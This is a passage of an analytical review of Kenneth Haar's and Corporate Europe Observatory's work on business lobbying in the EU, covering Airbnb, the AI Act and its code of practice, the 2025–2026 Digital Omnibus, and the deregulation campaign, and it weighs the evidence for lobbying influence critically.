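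In June 2022, about 20 months after the original proposal, the World Trade Organization's members adopted a much smaller change. It temporarily eased the rules for exporting vaccines made under a compulsory licence, which is a government's permission to make a patented product without the owner's consent. Haar thinks it would make hardly any difference.

### What research on lobbying can test

The book seems to have received little attention in scholarly journals, so the nearest academic test of its argument is research on who wins in EU law-making. A study by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen found business no more influential than other interests. They explain that a lobby tends to succeed or fail depending on whether officials and politicians help or oppose it, and that business often fails.

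This counts against any suggestion that companies usually get the laws they want. It also raises a problem for Haar's account of "Better Regulation", which he describes as a filter that makes it harder to propose rules that burden companies. If the filter worked well, companies would seldom need to fight the Commission's proposals, but they plainly do.

But the study provides little evidence about his larger claim, because its data begin when the Commission makes a proposal. When the Commission took McCreevy's low-key approach to hedge funds in 2006, there was no proposed hedge fund law to study. The EU's position on vaccine patents was never a legislative proposal either. And a comparison of recent laws can't show who shaped the treaties in the early 1990s. For that, Haar depends on the historical record of the Round Table, where it is hard to tell whether the group influenced policymakers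 or they already agreed with it.

If public actors decide which lobbies succeed, it matters where those actors get their aims. Haar says that after he published a report in 2018 on Airbnb's influence in Brussels, the Commission's internal market department invited him for coffee, and he was told that the office existed to give companies the best possible conditions to operate in the EU. An official who sees the job that way could side with Airbnb without being lobbied. This supports Haar's view that the institutions themselves are biased, but not necessarily his view that business made them so.

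### Four reforms

Haar ends the book with four proposals, which he calls a beginning. The first is to add a "Social Progress Protocol" to the EU treaties, so that neither economic freedoms nor competition rules would have priority over fundamental social rights. The European Trade Union Confederation proposed the protocol after four court rulings in 2007 and 2008 weakened protection against companies that undercut local wages and conditions with workers posted from abroad.

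His second proposal would let countries go further than single market rules when the EU can't agree on stricter ones. Article 114(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union currently allows this only if a country has new evidence and a problem specific to it. Haar wants to amend the article so that a government could, for example, ban the weedkiller glyphosate or restrict short-term rentals. In his discussion with Demirel, he said the Commission had cut back a French plan to ban domestic flights, and that airlines and airports had got the Commission to discipline the Dutch government over plans to shrink Schiphol airport. The obvious risk is that governments would use health or environmental rules to protect their own producers. Haar accepts that his change means a small step back from common rules, but he doesn't see a fully integrated market as an end in itself.

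The third is an end to austerity imposed by the EU. Haar wants:

- much less strict targets for debt and deficits;
- waivers that let eurozone countries spend more in a crisis and invest in the green transition;
- EU supervision of national economic policy reduced to recommendations, or abolished;
- an orderly way for a country to leave the euro.

He told Demirel that the Stability and Growth Pact, the 1997 agreement behind the EU's budget rules, leads straight to austerity in many countries. His favourite example of the wider problem is the weakening of French labour law in 2016 and 2017, which the EU had urged for years, though he adds that the EU was not solely responsible.

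Finally, Haar proposes giving the European Parliament and national parliaments more control over the Commission and requiring parliamentary support for all major EU strategies. He also suggests barring the Commission from associating with business lobby groups, under rules modelled on the international agreement that limits officials' contact with the tobacco industry.

Haar says all of these reforms require treaty changes, which need the support of all 27 governments, so he treats them more as benchmarks than as a plan. This seems too pessimistic, at least for the limits on lobbying. The Commission didn't need a treaty change to bar many of its officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists, and it could presumably go further in the same way.

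Stronger parliaments might not produce the policies Haar wants. In his 2025 supplement, he writes that the majority in the European Parliament elected in June 2024 was eager to push social and environmental concerns aside and support big business's demands.

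## Technology companies, the AI Act and deregulation, 2018 to 2026

Haar's work on the technology industry began with housing. *UnFairbnb* (2018) examines how Airbnb and similar rental platforms turned to the EU when cities began to restrict them. Paris, Barcelona, Berlin and other cities had introduced permits, limits on the number of nights or compulsory registration, because owners could earn far more from tourists than from long-term tenants. The platforms' trade association complained to the European Commission that four cities were breaking single market rules. Haar names Barcelona, Berlin, Paris and Amsterdam, but Corporate Europe Observatory's own summary of his report (2018) lists Brussels instead of Amsterdam.

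Airbnb's obligations depended largely on whether EU law treated it as an "information society" provider or an ordinary business. The rules are lighter for information society providers, and authorities can't make them monitor their websites for illegal listings. Without the platform's data, a city has to find illegal flats one at a time. Haar cites New York, where the attorney general obtained data on nearly 500,000 transactions and concluded that 72% of reservations had broken the law.

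Haar relied on Inside Airbnb for European cities, a project by the New York activist Murray Cox that collects data from Airbnb's own listings. Haar's table covers 18 places in April 2018. Most listings were for entire homes in 14 of them, including 87% of about 61,000 listings in Paris. He also looked at the share of listings with "high availability", meaning guests could book them for at least three months of the year. The shares were 28% in Amsterdam, 34% in Paris and 38% in Berlin, which he considers high for cities that restrict short lets.

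But these cities and Copenhagen, which he says also has strict rules, have the four lowest shares in his table, compared with 91% for Rome. This suggests that restrictions may work, so the table supports the cities better than Haar noticed. However, Barcelona, at 64%, doesn't fit the pattern, and availability measures what hosts offer, not how many nights they let.

Haar considers property speculation and the neglect of social housing bigger causes of high rents than Airbnb. Airbnb replies that disproportionate restrictions have coincided with rising housing costs for locals. This is weak evidence that the restrictions raise costs, since cities tend to restrict short-term rentals where rents are already rising.

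Haar feared that the complaint would lead the EU's top court to strike down the cities' rules. In 2019 the court ruled that Airbnb is an information society service, but in 2020 it upheld French permit rules because a housing shortage justified them. The EU has since adopted common rules on registering hosts and sharing data, which Airbnb says it welcomes. DW reports that the Commission, which Haar called "all too helpful" to the platforms, also wants to let local authorities limit short-term rentals.

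He kept following the platforms through access-to-documents requests. Early in 2022 three parts of the Commission replied to his requests about lobbying on platform work, such as driving or delivering food through an app. Early in 2023 two departments replied about short-term rentals. Both sets of replies came a few months after the Commission had proposed a law on the subject. He marked all five requests as partially successful.

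### Lobbying on the AI Act

Haar's colleagues did CEO's work on the AI Act. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment and policing, and leaves most others alone. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators also had to decide what to do about general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into almost any product. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the EU to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, which would have placed most duties on whoever put a model to use.

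Camille Schyns's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), published by Corporate Europe Observatory, uses internal documents to trace lobbying on the AI Act up to the final negotiations. She describes years of direct pressure, covert groups, experts funded by technology companies and a late intervention by the US government. By then the Parliament and the Council had narrowed the definition of AI and postponed the question of general-purpose systems.

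The Commission took early advice from a high-level expert group on AI, which Schyns says industry representatives dominated. Her complaint resembles those in Haar's reports on banks. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor in the group, proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), nobody took him seriously. Haar says on the People, Power, Politics Podcast that the Commission gets some of its experts on big technology platforms from the platforms themselves.

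CEO published *Byte by byte* without crediting an author. CEO searched the 12,924 meetings that MEPs had logged in 2023 by mid-October and found 277 with AI in the title or a related field. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. CEO also found 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

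Corporate Europe Observatory's (CEO) best-known figure on the AI Act, that 86% of these meetings were with industry, comes from the Commission count. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a CEO press statement with Bram Vranken as spokesman, repeated the figure during the final negotiations. In March 2024, however, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave 78% for the same year, without a count or an explanation.

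The most likely reason is that CEO calculated the first figure before the year ended, and the second included meetings that officials held or logged later. A much lower share of those later meetings would have had to be with industry, though. If there were 30 more, for example, only half could have been with industry. CEO may also have changed how it classified organisations. Both figures show a wide gap in access, but 78% is safer to use for the whole of 2023.

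Neither figure shows what the meetings achieved. *Byte by byte* has better evidence on that, though some of it is weaker than CEO suggests. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. Four days later the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. CEO concluded that Microsoft clearly had inside knowledge. It may have, but Google had already asked for a focus on "the most capable foundation models" in early September, so Microsoft didn't need inside knowledge to make the same request.

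CEO thinks two small European companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were decisive. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in six months. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, Stanislas Polu of the French company Dust wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. His account is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings because it connects a conversation to a decision. But the French government hoped to build its own AI industry, so it already had reasons to agree with him.

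In the December 2023 deal, negotiators dropped most of the binding duties that the Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models. They kept transparency rules, plus heavier duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. CEO noted in March 2024 that only GPT-4 was above that threshold. Many models have passed it since, so the heavier duties matter more than they seemed to then.

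### The code of practice

The law left many details on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office organised. For *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory worked with LobbyControl to interview participants and analyse confidential lobby papers. Google had complained that the other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. This was true by headcount, since only a few dozen of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved were developers.

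But the developers had their own workshops with the people in charge of drafting, while the other 350 or so organisations did not. In the larger meetings, those organisations had to submit questions through an app and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, officials were saying only minor changes were possible.

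Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, so they either coordinated or worked from a common text. The third draft included the change. The wording can't show why the drafters agreed, but lobbying probably played a part, because the request was specific and the change followed quickly. This is much stronger evidence of lobbying influence than the number of workshops.

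Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the process as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The Commission and the AI Office did not answer CEO's questions before publication. Industry did not get everything it wanted from the code either, and Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025.

### Comparing the Digital Omnibus with lobby papers

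In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a single law that would amend several existing ones, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal's clauses with industry's requests. The two groups also reported that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

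| Subject | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in high-risk areas that the provider judges not to be high-risk | No duty to register them (Dot Europe) | Delete the duty |
| High-risk rules in the AI Act | A delay until at least 12 months after technical standards are ready (DigitalEurope) | A delay of up to about 16 months for most uses |
| Data with names replaced by codes | Not personal data for a recipient who can't identify people (DigitalEurope) | Much the same |
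| People's requests for their own data | Companies may refuse if answering takes disproportionate effort (Google) | Companies may refuse if the person is abusing the right |

The first match is very close, but the last is not, because Google's text is about a company's costs and the Commission's is about a person's motives. The German government had asked for the Commission's version. The EU's top court had ruled along similar lines on coded data in September 2025, so the Commission had another source for that idea. CEO and LobbyControl themselves think insurers did more than technology companies to win the change on automated decisions.

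This kind of comparison also leaves out most of what lobbyists asked for and didn't get. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the changes to the AI Act "modest" in *AI omnibus* (2026). It wanted to remove registration requirements entirely, and to handle AI in machinery and radio equipment through those products' own safety laws. CEO would need to count these failures too to measure industry's success rate.

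CEO and LobbyControl add that Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times since the 2024 elections, compared with once in the previous term. Some of the increase must come from better disclosure, because MEPs now have to publish such meetings. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to accusations by campaign groups, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to comment on the analysis, but none did.

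### Haar on technology companies

Haar made his fullest public remarks on the industry in an interview with the People, Power, Politics Podcast in the second half of 2025. He mentions that the German edition of his book came out "a few months ago", and he expects a big fight over technology regulation "soon", which suggests that the Commission had not yet proposed the Digital Omnibus.

Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that technology companies want "all the leeway that they can get". He thinks their main aim is to stop rules that would reduce their profits or interfere with their business models. He said the fight had been about competition policy a couple of years earlier and that AI was now "the big deal". He thinks technology companies are more willing than most to fight the authorities in court. He didn't discuss the AI Act on the podcast, and he doesn't seem to have made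 any detailed public statement about it.

Haar said that in some recent, very important consultations the Commission had let in everyone who represented a big technology company and excluded groups that had worked on privacy and digital rights for years. He said officials used to explain such choices by saying they could deal with only a limited number of organisations, but now say that digital rights groups' expertise doesn't count because the rules don't directly affect them.

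That would be a poor reason to exclude anyone from a debate on data protection, because the people whose data companies use are affected, and few of them can attend a consultation in person. But Haar didn't name the consultations he meant, and his description is too strong for the code of practice, where rights groups took part but had worse access.

Haar also objected to the procedure. The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a big proposal, setting out the likely effects. Haar said that it skips this step and many consultations for omnibus laws because it is "hell-bent on deregulating as quickly as it can".

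The evidence for this is good in the case of Omnibus I, the first of these packages, which weakened rules on companies' social and environmental responsibilities. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission held a closed roundtable in February 2025 instead of a public consultation. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the roundtable's list were businesses or represented them, and 13 were NGOs. Transparency International EU needed 17 months and a confirmatory application to get the list. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the way the Commission had prepared the package.

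### The deregulation campaign

Haar traces the push for deregulation to the summer of 2022, when business groups began to press the Commission jointly as energy prices surged after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2024 industry leaders met von der Leyen privately at a BASF site in Antwerp. They had prepared ten demands, including an overhaul of "all relevant existing EU regulations". In his 2025 supplement, Haar writes that EU strategy papers fulfilled all ten within months of the 2024 elections, "albeit some more literally than others". This argument has the same weakness as his comparison of the Round Table's 1993 demands with later EU policy, and here he also counts promises in strategy papers as fulfilled demands.

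He also describes pressure from the Trump administration, which wants weaker EU rules on technology platforms, food and corporate sustainability. That pressure makes it harder to say how much European lobby groups achieved by themselves.

The Commission calls its programme simplification. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge, told the Parliament in November 2024 that "simplification does not mean deregulation" and that he would not lower social or environmental standards. In response, Haar cites a January 2025 strategy paper in which the Commission wrote of replacing "detailed control" with trust and incentives. Corporate Europe Observatory's *17 steps towards a deregulation* (2025) quotes the same phrase without the word "detailed", which makes the plan sound more radical than it was. Still, Omnibus I reduced companies' legal obligations as well as their paperwork, so Haar is right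 that simplification has included deregulation.

In 2025 he sent the Commission a request about the "28th regime", an EU rulebook that companies could choose instead of the laws of the 27 member states. The Commission had said it would cover "relevant aspects" of company, insolvency, labour and tax law. Haar warns that this could enable tax evasion and the undercutting of wages and working conditions. The danger depends on which aspects the Commission considers relevant. The Commission replied in October 2025, and the request was only partially successful.

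A month later he received the Commission's guidance on implementation dialogues, and marked that request as successful. Each commissioner must hold these meetings at least twice a year, partly to find rules to simplify. "Reality checks" serve a similar purpose, but officials hold them with selected practitioners, and the usual transparency rules don't apply. Haar sees both as ways for lobbyists to help choose which laws are weakened next.

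In April 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory published *This is what corporate capture looks like!*, a report on how business groups influence these decisions. This was Haar's main subject in 2025, though it isn't clear how much of the report is his work. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) summarises the report's figures. Business representatives made up 71% of participants in the implementation dialogues, and civil society 11%. In the 22 reality checks, business made up 79% of participants on average, and eight of the checks had no civil society participants.

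The Commission's general answer to such criticism is that it speaks with "workers, businesses, and citizens". It can also reasonably ask companies which rules are hard to follow, since they fill in the forms. But a company that finds a rule expensive may have little idea whether the rule protects anyone. A reality check without workers, consumers or environmental groups can measure a law's costs but will probably miss many of its benefits.

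The argument for simplification is strongest where companies can't yet comply. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the technical standards for high-risk AI would not be ready by August 2026, when most of the rules were due to apply, and that several governments were still setting up their enforcement authorities. The economic argument for the wider programme is less certain. The Commission has promised to cut red tape by 25% and save businesses €37.5 billion, but Antoine Vauchez objects in *Omnibus to nowhere* (Social Europe, 2026) that nobody has shown how this would produce growth.

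DIGITALEUROPE wanted further simplification, which Haar opposes, but it also shared one of his objections to omnibus laws, that the procedure was too hasty. The Commission had combined an urgent delay with lasting changes to the AI Act, and the association warned that this would force legislators to choose "urgency over quality". It asked for a separate law on the delay, to give the Parliament and the Council time to examine the lasting changes.

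The changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. They postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). DIGITALEUROPE had asked for both dates. The same law banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.
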